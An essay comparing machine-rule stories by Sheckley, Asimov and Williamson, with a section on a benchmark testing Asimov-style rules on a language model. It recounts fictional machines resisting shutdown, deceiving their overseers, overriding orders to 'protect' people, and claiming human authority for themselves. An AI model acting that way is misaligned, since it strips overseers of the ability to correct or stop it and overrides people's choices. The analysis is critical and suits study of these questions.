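# Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" compared with Asimov's Three Laws, Williamson's humanoids and Wiener's warnings

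## How the machines in "Watchbird" learn what counts as murder

In Robert Sheckley's science fiction short story "Watchbird" (1953), the United States government launches thousands of flying machines to prevent murder. The machines can revise their own definition of murder. They extend it step by step to butchery, fishing, surgery and ploughing, and within weeks parts of the country face famine. Sheckley (1928–2005) was an American satirist near the start of his career. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Sheckley, Robert*, his first story came out in May 1952, and "Watchbird" followed in the February 1953 issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction*, which printed much of his early work.

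Other writers of the period also wrote about machines that do harm while following their instructions. Isaac Asimov's robots are governed by the Three Laws, a ranked set of rules with human safety at the top. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids guard people from every danger and take away their freedom in doing so. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines in non-fiction, drawing on old tales of magic such as the sorcerer's apprentice. The four cases can be compared by asking what the makers tell the machine to do, who decides what the instruction means, whether harm through inaction counts, whether the machine protects itself, how people could stop it, and who is responsible.

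### The directive and its five conditions

In Sheckley's story, criminologists have found that most people who are about to kill give off unusual brain waves and glandular secretions. Their first detector was too big to move. Smaller units went into a few police stations, but officers could not reach the scene in time, so engineers put the detector into a flying machine. A watchbird detects these signs from the air, dives, and knocks the would-be killer down with an electric shock.

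Some killers do not show the signs. A watchbird that relied on them alone would stop an estimated 70% of murders, and to reach the remaining 30% the makers added learning circuits, Sheckley's name for the parts that let a watchbird form new definitions of murder from what it observes. Macintyre, chief engineer at one of the seven firms that build the birds, explains the result to his employer, Gelsen. It amounts to a directive, meaning a standing instruction that the machine follows without further orders, and it has five conditions:

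1. The purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence that consists of "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions" of one living organism by another.
3. Certain chemical and electrical changes give most murderers away.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without those changes.
5. Data that fit condition two can identify these others.

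Macintyre thinks this is foolproof, but condition two doesn't mention human beings or intent, and it makes no exception for law, consent or medical need. These omissions do no harm at first, because condition three limits the birds to acting on signals that criminologists found in human murderers. Conditions four and five let the birds attack without those signals, so anything that fits the wording of condition two becomes a target.

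### From the hired killer to the harvest

The watchbirds widen the definition in roughly this order.

| Whom the birds stop | What they protect | Why the case now counts as murder |
|---|---|---|
| A hired killer who feels nothing | His human target | The birds no longer need the brain waves |
| A slaughterhouse worker | Animals | Animals are living organisms |
| Prison staff at an execution | The condemned man | The definition has no exception for lawful killing |
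| A farmer with a whip | His horse | "Maltreating" is enough |
| Hunters and fishermen | Deer and fish | Animals are living organisms |
| An old man with a rolled newspaper | A fly | Size makes no difference |
| An engineer at the repair shop | A watchbird | The birds class themselves as living organisms |
| A surgeon | His patient | The definition has no exception for healing |
| A driver who wants a nap | His car's engine | A car is metal and runs, as a watchbird does |
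| Farmers at the plough | The Earth | The birds class the planet as a living organism |
| Farmers at harvest | Grain and potatoes | Plants are living organisms |

The makers added learning with hired killers in mind. Roger Greco, one such killer, gives off none of the usual signs as he aims at a stranger, but a watchbird identifies him by extrapolating from data that other birds have sent. It knocks him down twice. He keeps trying to aim, and the next shock kills him. The target walks to his car without noticing, and nobody in the story remarks on the death. Meanwhile, violent crime falls by half, then by half again, and Gelsen puts his early doubts aside.

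He is first troubled when he hears that a watchbird has stunned a slaughterhouse worker. He tells the meat packers to mechanise their slaughtering. As condition two is worded, this should work, since a machine that kills cattle is not a living organism, but it would fail later, once the watchbirds count machines as alive.

### What went wrong in the design

Most of the cases in the table fit condition two exactly as written. A deer and a fly are living organisms, and a scalpel breaks living tissue. The birds act on the words of the instruction without the unstated exceptions that a person would assume. Jesse Willis, writing at SFFaudio, takes the whole story to be about the difference between a killing and a murder, and these cases support him. But no ordinary reading of "living organism" includes the car or the planet. The birds include them because nobody defined the term, so they extend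 it by analogy with cases they have already accepted.

After hundreds of complaints, Macintyre concludes that the makers forgot to qualify the conditions. "We figured the watchbirds would think as we do," he tells Gelsen, and he proposes a restricting circuit to inform the birds that some acts that look like murder are not. Gelsen doubts that anyone could specify the exceptions. He argues that people would first have to know exactly what murder is and why, and that if they knew that, they would not need watchbirds. The last point is a quip, since a perfect understanding of murder would not stop a man with a gun, but his doubt about the exceptions has some merit. A list could easily have exempted butchers, surgeons and executioners, whose work everyone knew about in advance, but it is hard to imagine an engineer thinking to exempt a driver switching off his engine.

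In a single machine, a missing exception would have caused a few bad incidents, but the watchbirds instantly share each new fact or definition with every other bird over a network, and no human checks it first. The birds therefore decide jointly what the directive means, and their makers find out afterwards by telephone. The seven firms also build to one standard design, so no region has a different model to fall back on.

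The birds also have no central control. They fly independently and return once a week for a repair check, so when Washington orders a temporary shutdown, the firms can only switch them off one by one as they arrive. Monroe, another manufacturer, switches off about a quarter of his. Then a watchbird at Gelsen's plant knocks out the senior control engineer, who had tried to turn it off. Gelsen protests that the machines have no sense of self-preservation. He is right about the design, which includes nothing like the last of Asimov's Three Laws, which tells a robot to preserve itself. He works out that the birds still in the air must have correlated the data from the Monroe shutdown and concluded that they were living organisms too. The directive to protect life now covers the birds themselves, and it outranks the built-in order to return for repair. The shutdown failed because it was slow enough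 for the remaining birds to learn from it, which a switch that stopped them all at once would have prevented.

Once the watchbirds count themselves as alive, they count other machines as alive too. They treat turning off a radio as killing it, because its voice stops and its tubes grow cold.

The watchbirds begin to kill deliberately because they misread evidence. By their count, murder and violent crime have increased "geometrically" since they began work, but the increase comes from their wider definition of murder. If a bird that logs ten attacks on people in a week starts logging attacks on fish and flies as well, its total may pass a thousand even though people behave as before. The watchbirds compare the new total with the old one and infer that their first methods have failed. Their original directives, which the makers wrote, allow them to kill a murderer if all other means fail,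 so they begin to shock to kill. They kill wolves for attacking rabbits and electrocute rabbits for eating vegetables. Read literally, condition two makes a watchbird a murderer if it counts as a living organism and electrocutes a rabbit, though Sheckley does not discuss this.

The watchbirds do not count harm through inaction as murder. Sheckley writes that starvation did not concern them, "since it was an act of omission", and that they attended only to acts of commission. Cattle starve in their pens in Chicago because farmers in the Midwest cannot cut hay, and a patient dies while a watchbird keeps the surgeon from operating. The directive has no equivalent of the clause in Asimov's First Law that forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The old man with the newspaper dies from a watchbird's own act, a mild shock that his weak heart cannot take, but the directive gives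 no weight to what happens to an aggressor.

People also end up less safe from one another. A few thousand birds now have countless millions of "murders" to prevent, which leaves them little time for human killers. The police recall their homicide detectives, and their captain says that homicide is up 50% and that there is more murder than ever. Officer Celtrics, who had lost his post in Homicide to the machines, explains that the watchbirds are "too busy guarding cars and slugging spiders".

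### Gelsen's objection and Macintyre's answer

Gelsen has had doubts since the opening scene, in which the manufacturers meet a government representative to have the project approved. He fully supports a machine to stop murder, but he objects to the learning circuits, which he thinks give it a "pseudo-consciousness" and let it make decisions that rightfully belong to human beings. The representative makes a strong case for keeping them. He points out that Gelsen himself testified that the watchbird would not be fully efficient without the circuits, and argues that nothing else can stop a murderer before he strikes. He adds that restricting the machine on philosophical grounds would be unfair to the innocent people who die every year. Another company president says the watchbird will only reinforce decisions that honest men have always made, and Gelsen unhappily gives way.

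Gelsen tries again in private with Macintyre, who suspects him of a common fear, that the machines will become conscious and try to rule the world. Macintyre points out that an M.I.T. calculator is much more complex than a watchbird and has no consciousness. He says the watchbirds respond to stimuli and are no more dangerous than a car, an IBM calculator or a thermometer. Gelsen calls the machine inhuman. Macintyre considers that its best feature, because it has no emotions, does not reason as people do, and nobody can bribe or drug it.

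Macintyre is right about consciousness, since Sheckley tells the reader directly that the birds have none and feel neither accomplishment nor fear of failure as they work. The review site SFF Remembrance describes this as almost a reversal of the stock plot in which a robot becomes self-aware. But the damage the birds do does not depend on consciousness, so their lack of it is not reassuring. Macintyre's comparison with a thermometer fails because a thermometer, unlike a watchbird, cannot change the definition of what it detects. Gelsen comes closest to the real danger when he observes that the watchbirds can act on what they learn and that "no one is monitoring them". Macintyre has no answer to this and asks Gelsen to take an engineer's word for it.

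### The Hawks

Since the watchbirds no longer come in for repair, Macintyre expects them to wear out in six months to a year. Gelsen asks what people will eat in the meantime. Macintyre thinks of Australia, where a germ that attacks only rabbits had nearly ended a rabbit plague. The engineers of the seven firms then design a machine called the Hawk to hunt watchbirds.

The manufacturers meet again to put the plan into action. The president of Monroe begins by saying that the watchbird was a government project, so the government is morally and financially responsible for it. The representative replies that this need not concern them now. Gelsen then proposes letting the watchbirds run down by themselves. He wants his colleagues to admit their mistake and start again with machines that do not serve "as judges and teachers and fathers". The proposal nearly causes a riot. Monroe's president answers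 that people are dying, crops are failing and famine has started in some places. Gelsen, who had raised the question of food himself, does not answer this serious objection. He offers no way to feed anyone during the months his plan would take, and can only predict that the cure will be worse than the disease. The representative warns him that refusing to cooperate will be treason, and Gelsen leaves the room unsure whether he knew what he meant.

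The Hawks are faster, stronger and better armoured than the watchbirds, and their learning circuits work more quickly. The government wanted results fast, so the engineers left out both remote control and restricting circuits. The hunt slows almost at once. The Hawks bring down seventy-two watchbirds one day and fifty the next, because each bird that falls sends information to the rest, and the survivors are learning to take cover. Sheckley says only that there are "thousands" of watchbirds. If there were six thousand and the Hawks destroyed sixty a day, the hunt would take more than three months.

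Gelsen asks Macintyre what the Hawks will hunt when the watchbirds have gone, and advises him to design something to hunt the Hawks. He does not blame the engineer. "It's me. It's everyone," he says, while forwarding several dozen lawsuits to the government. The Hawks' sole function is to kill, and so far they have hunted one metallic type of living organism. In the last lines a Hawk discovers that other types exist, "which had to be murdered". The problem is again the term "living organism", which nobody defined for the watchbirds. SFF Remembrance compares the ending with that of Sheckley's earlier story "The Leech", where a short-term remedy also threatens to cause a larger disaster. Gelsen was right about the Hawks, though nothing in the story shows that the country could have survived the wait he proposed.

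### Sheckley's sources and later readers

No known evidence shows that Sheckley drew on Asimov, Williamson or Wiener for "Watchbird". He described his early career in a 2004 autobiographical essay, printed in *Sheckley, Robert 1928-*. He names Edgar Allan Poe as an early influence, lists Jack London, Henry Kuttner, Guy de Maupassant and O. Henry among his masters, and says that he had "no specific method" for finding ideas. He mentions "Watchbird" only because he sold it to the television series *The Outer Limits*. The studio asked him what a watchbird looked like and how to show one on screen, and he asked to leave the project. He mentions Asimov once, as someone who encouraged him and was also a client of the literary agent Frederik Pohl, and does not mention Williamson or Wiener.

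Sheckley probably read Asimov's robot stories, but that is a guess. In the essay, he lists six magazines that he read as a boy and adds that he has forgotten others. *Astounding*, which published "With Folded Hands" and several of Asimov's robot stories, is not among the six. Kuttner is a better-documented link, since he wrote "The Proud Robot" (1943), about a vain machine, which SF Encyclopedia's *Robots* singles out among the comic robots of the pulp magazines. The same entry attributes the resemblance between "Watchbird" and other robot stories of its time to a general change of mood after 1945, when the atom bomb made science fiction writers more suspicious of technology. Most robot stories of the 1950s involved some conflict between people and machines.

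Boing Boing's *Robert Sheckley nailed the problem with drones in 1953* (2013) presented the story as a forecast of armed drones. Readers objected that human pilots still controlled the drones of the day, and one compared the birds' growing definition of murder to bureaucratic "mission creep". A University of Sydney blog review, *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* (2026), treats the story as a warning about using AI to solve human problems, and blames the combination of learning with "absolute literal-mindedness". SFF Remembrance finds Sheckley's position hard to make out, because the birds rescue a man from the electric chair but also keep a surgeon from saving his patient.

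## How the rules work and fail in Asimov's robot stories

A watchbird's only duty is to stop murder. Isaac Asimov, an American writer, gave his robots three directives and ranked them so that a robot follows the higher one when two conflict. The makers build these rules into the deepest level of each robot's "positronic" brain, a fictional device Asimov invented.

### The Three Laws

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, set out all three rules together for the first time:

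1. First Law: "A robot may not injure a human being", and it may not "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. Second Law: a robot must obey the orders that people give it, unless an order would conflict with the First Law.
3. Third Law: a robot must protect its own existence, provided that doing so does not conflict with either of the other Laws.

Asimov credited the Laws to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, and a conversation they had in December 1940, but Campbell maintained that Asimov already had them in mind and only needed to state them. The second half of the First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Asimov traced this clause to a satirical poem by the Victorian writer Arthur Hugh Clough, whose version of the Ten Commandments follows "Thou shalt not kill" with "but needst not strive officiously to keep alive". The clause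 removes that exception for robots, but the exception still applies to the watchbirds, which ignore omissions.

The Laws protect only human beings, so a robot could butcher a cow or switch off a car without breaking them. But they don't define "human being" or "harm", and those two terms cause most of the trouble in the later stories.

### "Runaround": two Laws in balance

"Runaround" takes place on Mercury in 2015. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have come to reopen a mining station, and the equipment that shields them from the sun is failing. They need selenium to repair it. Donovan sends their robot, Speedy, to a pool of selenium 17 miles away. Five hours later, Speedy is still there, running in circles around the pool and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

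Powell works out why. Each Law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, and the stronger potential decides what the robot does. Normally the Second Law produces a higher potential than the Third, so a robot will walk into danger if someone orders it to. But the manufacturer strengthened Speedy's Third Law because the robot is as expensive as a battleship. Donovan also gave his order casually, without saying that two men would die if they didn't get the selenium. Saying so would presumably have brought in the First Law from the start. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which attacks iron at that temperature, so the danger to Speedy increases as it gets closer to the pool. At a certain distance, the drive to turn back equals the drive to obey.

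The story gives no figures, but invented ones show how this produces a circle. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 400/r², where r is its distance from the pool. The two are equal when 4 = 400/r², so r = 10. At a distance of 8 the push is 6.25, which exceeds the pull and drives Speedy outwards. At a distance of 12 the push is only about 2.8, and the pull brings it back in. Nothing stops it from moving sideways, so it runs around a circle of radius 10. If Donovan had spoken urgently enough to raise the pull to 16, the radius would have been 5. (The formula fails very close to the pool, where it makes the danger infinite. Real gas would reach some maximum concentration, and a strong enough order would then take Speedy all the way in.)

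The same arithmetic explains why the engineers' first plan fails. Speedy is too confused to take a new order, so they cannot increase the pull. Donovan suggests driving the robot back towards them by increasing the danger instead. They have two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which releases carbon monoxide in the heat. If the extra gas raises the push to 900/r², the radius grows to 15, then shrinks back to 10 as the gas drifts away. Speedy does retreat, then returns to its old path. Powell realises that changing the danger only moves the point of balance, and that they need something outside both rules. He walks out into the sun, too far to get back by himself, and calls for help. The First Law breaks the deadlock, and Speedy carries him into the shade. Donovan then sends it to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in 42 minutes.

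Speedy fails in this story because he weighs the Laws against each other, not because anyone misreads a word. A robot that followed the text of the Laws would have gone straight to the pool, because the Third Law gives way to any order, however casual. But Donovan's casual tone gave the order less weight, and the manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law because Speedy was expensive. Either would have been harmless without the other.

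The First Law seems to be exempt from this weighing. The makers of the older robots had tried to reassure the public by designing them to move only with a human rider. When Powell is in danger, one of these robots comes after him without a rider and ignores his order to stop. The robot is trying to save his life, but its disobedience also shows that nobody can call off a robot that believes a person is in danger.

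### "Little Lost Robot": cutting the inaction clause

That problem leads the characters in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), collected in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), to tamper with the First Law. At Hyper Base, a research station among the asteroids, physicists sometimes work for short periods in gamma radiation. The dose does not hurt them, but gamma rays can destroy a positronic brain. Robots kept rushing in to drag the men out, and some were destroyed. When the men argued that a person could safely stay for half an hour, the robots replied that he might forget and stay for an hour. Strict orders to keep out did not help, because obedience is only the Second Law. The government therefore had the manufacturer, U.S. Robots, build a few robots with the First Law cut down to "No robot may harm a human being".

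The robots' reasoning had some basis in the First Law, because its inaction clause sets no minimum level of risk. A robot that follows the clause strictly has grounds to interrupt almost anything a person does. Williamson's humanoids, which appeared in print the same year, apply that reasoning to a whole society.

One of the modified robots, Nestor 10, irritates a physicist, who swears at it and tells it to go and lose itself. It obeys by hiding among 62 normal robots of the same model. Susan Calvin, who studies how robots behave under the Laws as the company's "robopsychologist", wants all 63 destroyed.

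Calvin's first reason is that all normal life resents domination, especially by something inferior. Robots are stronger than people and in some ways cleverer, she says, and only the First Law keeps them obedient. Peter Bogert, the company's mathematician, teases her for having a "Frankenstein Complex", Asimov's term for the fear that a creation will turn on its maker. He points out that the company has modified the First Law, not removed it, and challenges her to name one way such a robot could harm anybody.

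She describes a robot that drops a heavy weight above a man, knowing it can catch the weight in time. The shortened Law allows the robot to let go because it can still save him. Once the weight is falling, the Law also allows the robot to change its mind and do nothing, because gravity would then cause the harm.

Bogert calls this "an awful stretch of imagination", but Calvin's logic is sound as long as the robot intends to catch the weight when it lets go, since otherwise it would be choosing to harm the man. The argument proves that the shortened Law leaves a gap, but not why a robot would use it. To explain that, Calvin relies on her claim about resentment, which she simply carries over from living things to machines. The plot supports her, since Nestor 10 tries to attack her when she finally exposes it, although she thinks that what remained of the First Law was still holding it back.

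Her tests also show that the complete First Law is less reliable than the general in charge assumes. In the first test, a weight falls towards a seated man and a beam knocks it aside at the last moment. All 63 robots rush forward, including Nestor 10, which is only pretending to be under compulsion. Calvin then places electric cables between the robots and the man and tells the robots that touching them will kill them. She expects the normal robots to go to their deaths and Nestor 10 to stay seated, but none moves. One robot, evidently Nestor 10, has persuaded the others that a robot destroyed on the way saves nobody and cannot help anyone later. So 62 robots with the inaction clause intact sit still while, as far as they know, a man is about to be crushed. In the last test, Calvin tells them deadly gamma rays block the way, but uses harmless infrared. Only Nestor 10 has learned enough physics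 at the base to tell the difference. It gets up, expecting the rest to do the same, and gives itself away.

Sheckley's machines were never given an inaction clause, so they can let people die without resentment or a trick with a weight. Adding the clause might have made them let the surgeon work, since his patient dies when they stop him. But they would also have had to protect every plant and insect from hunger, weather and disease. No machine could do that, so the clause would have helped only if somebody had first defined whom it protected.

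### "The Evitable Conflict": from each human to humanity

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines themselves change whom the First Law protects. Four giant positronic computers, called the Machines, direct the world's economy, one for each region. Stephen Byerley, who holds the world's highest office, has found small errors. There is too much steel, a canal is two months late, and a mercury mine is producing less than it should. Waste in the Eastern Region is still tiny but has risen roughly a hundredfold, from about a thousandth of 1% of output to nearly a tenth of 1%. Engineers cannot check the Machines because they developed them in ten steps, using each generation of brain to help design the next. When Byerley's staff asked a Machine about the steel, it replied that "the matter admits of no explanation".

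Byerley notices that the errors involve members of the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines. He suspects the members of disobeying the Machines to discredit them, and plans to outlaw the group. Calvin tells him that disobedience could not cause the errors, because a Machine would learn how far a given executive tends to stray from its advice and adjust the advice to compensate. She concludes that the Machines are making the errors on purpose.

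As Calvin reconstructs the Machines' reasoning, they work for everybody rather than for any one person, so the First Law has become a rule against harming humanity or letting it come to harm through inaction. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and destroying the Machines is the most likely cause of future disruption. They must therefore preserve themselves first, and they are quietly moving their opponents out of positions of power. The owner of one iodine plant loses his business to a more efficient rival and becomes an engineer in the new plant. Calvin says that a Machine will harm a person only minimally, and only to save a greater number.

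Asimov's Machines protect themselves because they conclude that people depend on them. This reasoning moves self-preservation from the bottom of the ranking to the top, though nobody has changed the Laws. Sheckley's watchbirds also protect themselves, but because they class themselves as living organisms.

The two kinds of widening also affect people differently. The watchbirds lengthen the list of things that nobody may injure, and they protect everything on it equally. The Machines replace a duty to each person with a duty to the total, which lets them trade one person's interests against everyone else's. Sheckley presents the watchbirds' growing list as a disaster. In Asimov's story, Byerley says "How horrible!" and Calvin answers "Perhaps how wonderful!" She argues that humanity has never controlled its own future, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces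 that it did not understand. The Machines, she says, do understand them and can end war.

Calvin has some evidence for her theory. The engineer in charge of the canal insists that he followed the Machine's figures and that it later gave different ones. The Machine also failed to warn the owner of the iodine plant that he should modernise or merge. Neither fact would make much sense if these men had merely disobeyed, as Byerley thinks. But Calvin admits that she is guessing, and her optimism goes well beyond her evidence. She tells Byerley that the best future for humanity might be a pastoral society, a caste system or anarchy, and that only the Machines know. If she cannot recognise a good outcome, she cannot know that the Machines have understood "harm" correctly. Even if people discovered that the Machines had misunderstood it, they could not act, because by her own account the Machines'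 control of the economy makes them impossible to stop.

Asimov also makes the Machines more competent than Sheckley makes the watchbirds. The Machines allow for the people who will ignore them, while the watchbirds count more murders because they have widened the definition, then mistake the increase for a crime wave. Much of the difference between the two endings comes from this choice by the authors, so "The Evitable Conflict" is weak evidence that widening a definition can be safe.

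Calvin thinks the Machines hide their reasons because the truth would make people unhappy, and unhappiness is a kind of harm. For the same reason, a mind-reading robot in "Liar!", an earlier story in the same book, tells people what they want to hear. Calvin drives it insane by confronting it with a dilemma it cannot resolve, and says the robot deserved it.

### ". . . That Thou Art Mindful of Him": who counts as human

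The 1974 story ". . . That Thou Art Mindful of Him" is about the other undefined term, "human being." U.S. Robots wants to sell robots on Earth. In space, robots have mostly dealt with trained scientists and engineers, but on Earth they will also meet irresponsible people, and the Second Law requires them to obey everyone. The company builds a series of robots called George that can learn to judge whose orders they should obey. Its research director points out to one of them, George Ten, that the Laws don't define "human beings."

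George Ten consults its predecessor, George Nine. They advise the company to start with simple robot birds and insects, which would look after the environment and get the public used to robots. These would do so little that they would not need the Three Laws. The company then switches the Georges off and puts them in storage, where they continue their discussion in the brief moments when they have enough power. They agree that a robot should prefer the orders of an educated, principled and rational person, and that physical features such as skin colour or disability are irrelevant. By that standard they qualify better than almost anybody. They conclude that they are human beings in the sense that matters and their own orders should come first.

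The Georges and the watchbirds are both machines that can learn, and both interpret a term their makers left undefined so that it includes themselves. The watchbirds gain only protection, but the Georges also gain authority, because the Second Law requires robots to obey human beings. The Georges also reason much better than the watchbirds. Most readers would want a robot to disregard skin colour, and the Georges merely apply the same principle to a metal body. Better reasoning would therefore not have saved the makers, who needed to settle what "human being" meant before asking a machine to work it out.

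### Asimov's own view

Asimov did not intend most of these stories as warnings. In a discussion from October 1976, published as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov* (Ingersoll, 1987), he said that he did not think of robots as monsters that would destroy their creators, because he assumed that the people who build them "will also know enough to build safeguards into them". He had written dozens of stories to show that nobody need suffer from the Frankenstein complex. The 1974 story was a deliberate exception. Someone had asked him for the ultimate robot story, and he decided that the only way to write one was to get around the Three Laws. Indignant fans asked how he could bring back an idea he had spent years denouncing. He replied that he had thought of a dramatic story and was not going to let his own beliefs get in the way.

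One objection is that the plots depend on the Laws failing. The critic James Gunn suggested in 1982 that the robot stories are variations on the ambiguity in the Laws, and there would be little to tell if the Laws always worked as people expected. Asimov's remark about drama partly answers this, since a writer needs something to go wrong. Two of the stories also give him some support. The First Law saves both engineers at the end of "Runaround", and the danger in "Little Lost Robot" comes from weakening that Law.

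But "Little Lost Robot" fits poorly with his assumption about builders. U.S. Robots knew how to include the safeguard but removed part of it because the government offered a fortune and threatened hostile legislation if the company refused, and nobody told Calvin. The two later stories are even harder to reconcile with his reassurance, because in them the Laws are intact and people lose control while robots apply them.

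Asimov might not have minded that outcome. In the same conversation in Ingersoll, he said that machines should replace people once they are intelligent enough to do so. He thought people were looking after the Earth so badly that replacing them would be good for other forms of life. His confidence in safeguards is therefore only that robots will not attack their makers, which offers little reassurance to someone who wants people to remain in charge.

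### Testing written rules on a language model

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, tested Asimov's Laws and many other sets of rules on a present-day AI system. They asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an important decision, and collected 824 films, television programmes, novels and science books. For each decision, the model described the situation from the machine's point of view, recorded what the machine did and invented alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

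People labelled answers as desirable or undesirable for only 51 of the questions, which came from six works, including "Runaround". The main results use the 189 answers on which all the human judges agreed. The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model the company has since replaced, matched it 79.4% of the time without written rules and up to 95.8% with them.

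An amended version of the Three Laws, which a model had rewritten after listing possible ethical problems with them, scored highest in this test. Asimov's original wording scored 91.0%, as did a single instruction to do what is best for humanity. This suggests that much of the agreement comes from what the model had already learned and little from the wording of the rules. Sermanet and colleagues then prompted the model to swap its understanding of good and bad. The original Laws fell to 70.9% and the amended version to 45.0%, while a list of 128 detailed rules still scored 92.3%.

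The rise from 79.4% to 95.8% probably overstates the benefit of written rules. With rules, the model had to judge whether an answer broke them, which is usually easier than judging whether it was desirable, as the model had to do without rules. Excluding answers the judges disagreed on also removed many of the hardest cases. The fictional machines' low score is unsurprising, since writers choose moments when things go wrong, as Asimov said of science fiction in general.

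The scenarios are not always faithful to the original texts either, because the model generated them from memory without being given those texts. In its account of *The Terminator*, for example, the computer Skynet launches a nuclear strike to preserve the planet, but in the film it sees humans as a threat to itself.

The largest gap is between answering questions and acting. The model was given a description and classified a proposed answer, but it did not have to act. At Hyper Base, Calvin interviewed 63 robots for five hours and could not tell from their answers which one was dangerous, and she found it only by sitting under the falling weight herself.

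## How protection becomes captivity in Williamson's "With Folded Hands"

At Hyper Base, Asimov's robots dragged physicists out of mild radiation in case the men forgot to leave. The American writer Jack Williamson (1908–2006) imagined a whole society run by machines that were just as overprotective. Astounding Science Fiction (1947) printed his story "With Folded Hands" in its July issue. According to the tagline, it was good to serve and obey mankind, but to protect "was to destroy". Williamson's machines, the humanoids, follow one standing order, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

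### From a free trial to brain surgery

In the story, the humanoids gain their power over people by being very good servants. The question in the publisher's blurb at Barnes & Noble is whether they are perfect servants or perfect masters.

Underhill sells household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. Walking home from work, he finds a new shop where small black humanoids greet him by name. A single brain, Humanoid Central, controls them all from the planet Wing IV, 109 light-years away, so whatever one humanoid learns, all of them know. His own androids are clumsy. That evening, the one in his house clears away an uneaten dinner, and he has to repeat his order slowly, in the right pitch and rhythm, before it sets the table again.

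The humanoids begin with a free trial. Underhill orders the humanoid in his kitchen to get out, but his wife Aurora has accepted it, and it will leave only if she asks. She doesn't want to, because it has done her hair, cleaned the house, cooked and given their daughter a music lesson. The humanoids also ask Underhill to sign over all his property in exchange for permanent service. He replies that he prefers to run his own business and take care of himself, but the humanoid tells him that this is "impossible, under the Prime Directive".

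Underhill never signs, but he loses the business anyway. One of his salesmen quits because a humanoid has told him that he doesn't need to work. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' large deposit, refuses Underhill another loan, and humanoids are soon running the bank too. Every judge and attorney already has a humanoid assistant, so the humanoids bankrupt him within days, and one of them bulldozes his shop.

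The humanoids restrict what people may do. One stops Underhill for running a red light, politely asks him to be careful, and explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, notes that Aurora may no longer cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, or read novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations.

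The ban on novels shows that the humanoids count distress as harm. The Prime Directive does not mention happiness, but the humanoids promise "safety and happiness" from the start, and their inventor says he built the system to secure both. To the humanoids, a person who is safe but miserable therefore still needs help, and if comfort fails, they use drugs, hypnosis or brain surgery. They tell Underhill that they cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another". Operating on a man who is merely discontented protects nobody else, so they presumably class the operation as medicine.

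### Why "guard" defeats "obey"

The Prime Directive requires the humanoids to serve, obey and guard people but, unlike Asimov's Laws, does not rank these duties. The humanoids put guarding ahead of obeying. Suppose Underhill wants to drive to his office, with a one-in-a-million risk of a serious accident, and a humanoid driver would cut the risk to one in a billion. The gain is tiny, but the humanoid takes the wheel because the directive sets no level of risk below which his wishes take priority. Humanoids can do almost anything more safely than people can, so they end up obeying very few orders.

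The watchbirds ignore starving people because nobody told them to prevent harm caused by inaction. The humanoids' only job is to prevent harm, and they have the resources to do it everywhere.

The humanoids' duty to "serve" can also override their duty to "obey", even when nobody is in danger. They rebuild Underhill's house with sliding doors that he cannot open himself. He asks for doorknobs so he can enter the bathroom without calling for help. A humanoid answers that people do not need to open doors, because its service "includes every task".

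### Why the inventor cannot undo his work

Aurora's new lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. As a young physicist on Wing IV, he wrote a few pages of mathematics about the forces that hold atomic nuclei together. He saw no use for the work, and the military let him publish it. A year later he realised that it could be used to make a beam that split heavy atoms at a distance, even those in silver coins. Others had realised it too, and the war that followed killed most life on the planet.

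Sledge then designed machines to clear the ruins. He wanted them to obey built-in commands forever, so that nobody could use them for war, but some politicians and adventurers wanted unrestricted machines to loot other planets. He fled to an empty continent and built Central there, designing it to resist interference by "human selfishness or fanaticism".

For years Sledge believed that he had ended war and poverty. Then a stranger got past the defences and tried to shoot him. The humanoids operated on the man. Afterwards he recognised Sledge but had forgotten wanting to kill him, and he kept whispering that he liked the humanoids. Sledge went to find out why anyone would hate him. He learned that the humanoids had banned most active sports as dangerous, and science because laboratories can produce dangerous things. Scholarship had become pointless because the humanoids could answer any question.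 They had even prevented suicide by removing anything lethal.

Sledge decided to change the directive so that people could take risks and live with the consequences. This would have lifted the bans, but scholars would still have known that the humanoids already had the answers to their questions.

The humanoids did not let Sledge make the change. He had given himself an immunity that forbade them to touch him, enter the place where he was or limit his freedom unless he asked. They ignored this immunity when he tried to reach the crucial relays, and sent him away from the planet. They still respect it when he poses no threat. After his third armed attack on Wing IV, they erased his companions' memories of the attack but took his weapons and released him. In Two Rivers they stay out of his rented rooms, although he has a bad heart and barely eats. In practice, the humanoids' priorities are,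 in order, protecting the directive, respecting Sledge's immunity, guarding people and obeying them.

Sledge had good reason to lock the directive. He had seen people turn his research into a weapon, and anyone who captured him could have forced him to use an override. But he protected the directive from bad people without preparing for the possibility that it was itself bad. If he had tried the humanoids in one inhabited town before sealing Central, he might have discovered the problem in time. He blames himself, with some justice, since he also helped plan the methods the humanoids used to enter new worlds with the least opposition, which put Underhill out of business.

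A single brain, Central, controls every humanoid, which gives Sledge a single target that the watchbirds' makers never had. In the apartment over Underhill's garage, he builds a device to destroy Central from 109 light-years away. He believes the humanoids apply their knowledge perfectly but cannot create anything new, so they will not expect a beam that fuses light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. The beam should set off a chain reaction in the seas of Wing IV and stop every humanoid at once, although the flash would take about a century to reach Two Rivers.

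Underhill helps Sledge, but the attack fails. The humanoids take Sledge away and operate on him. He returns with no memory of his past life and says he is happy. The humanoids drive Underhill home, and he sits in the car with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

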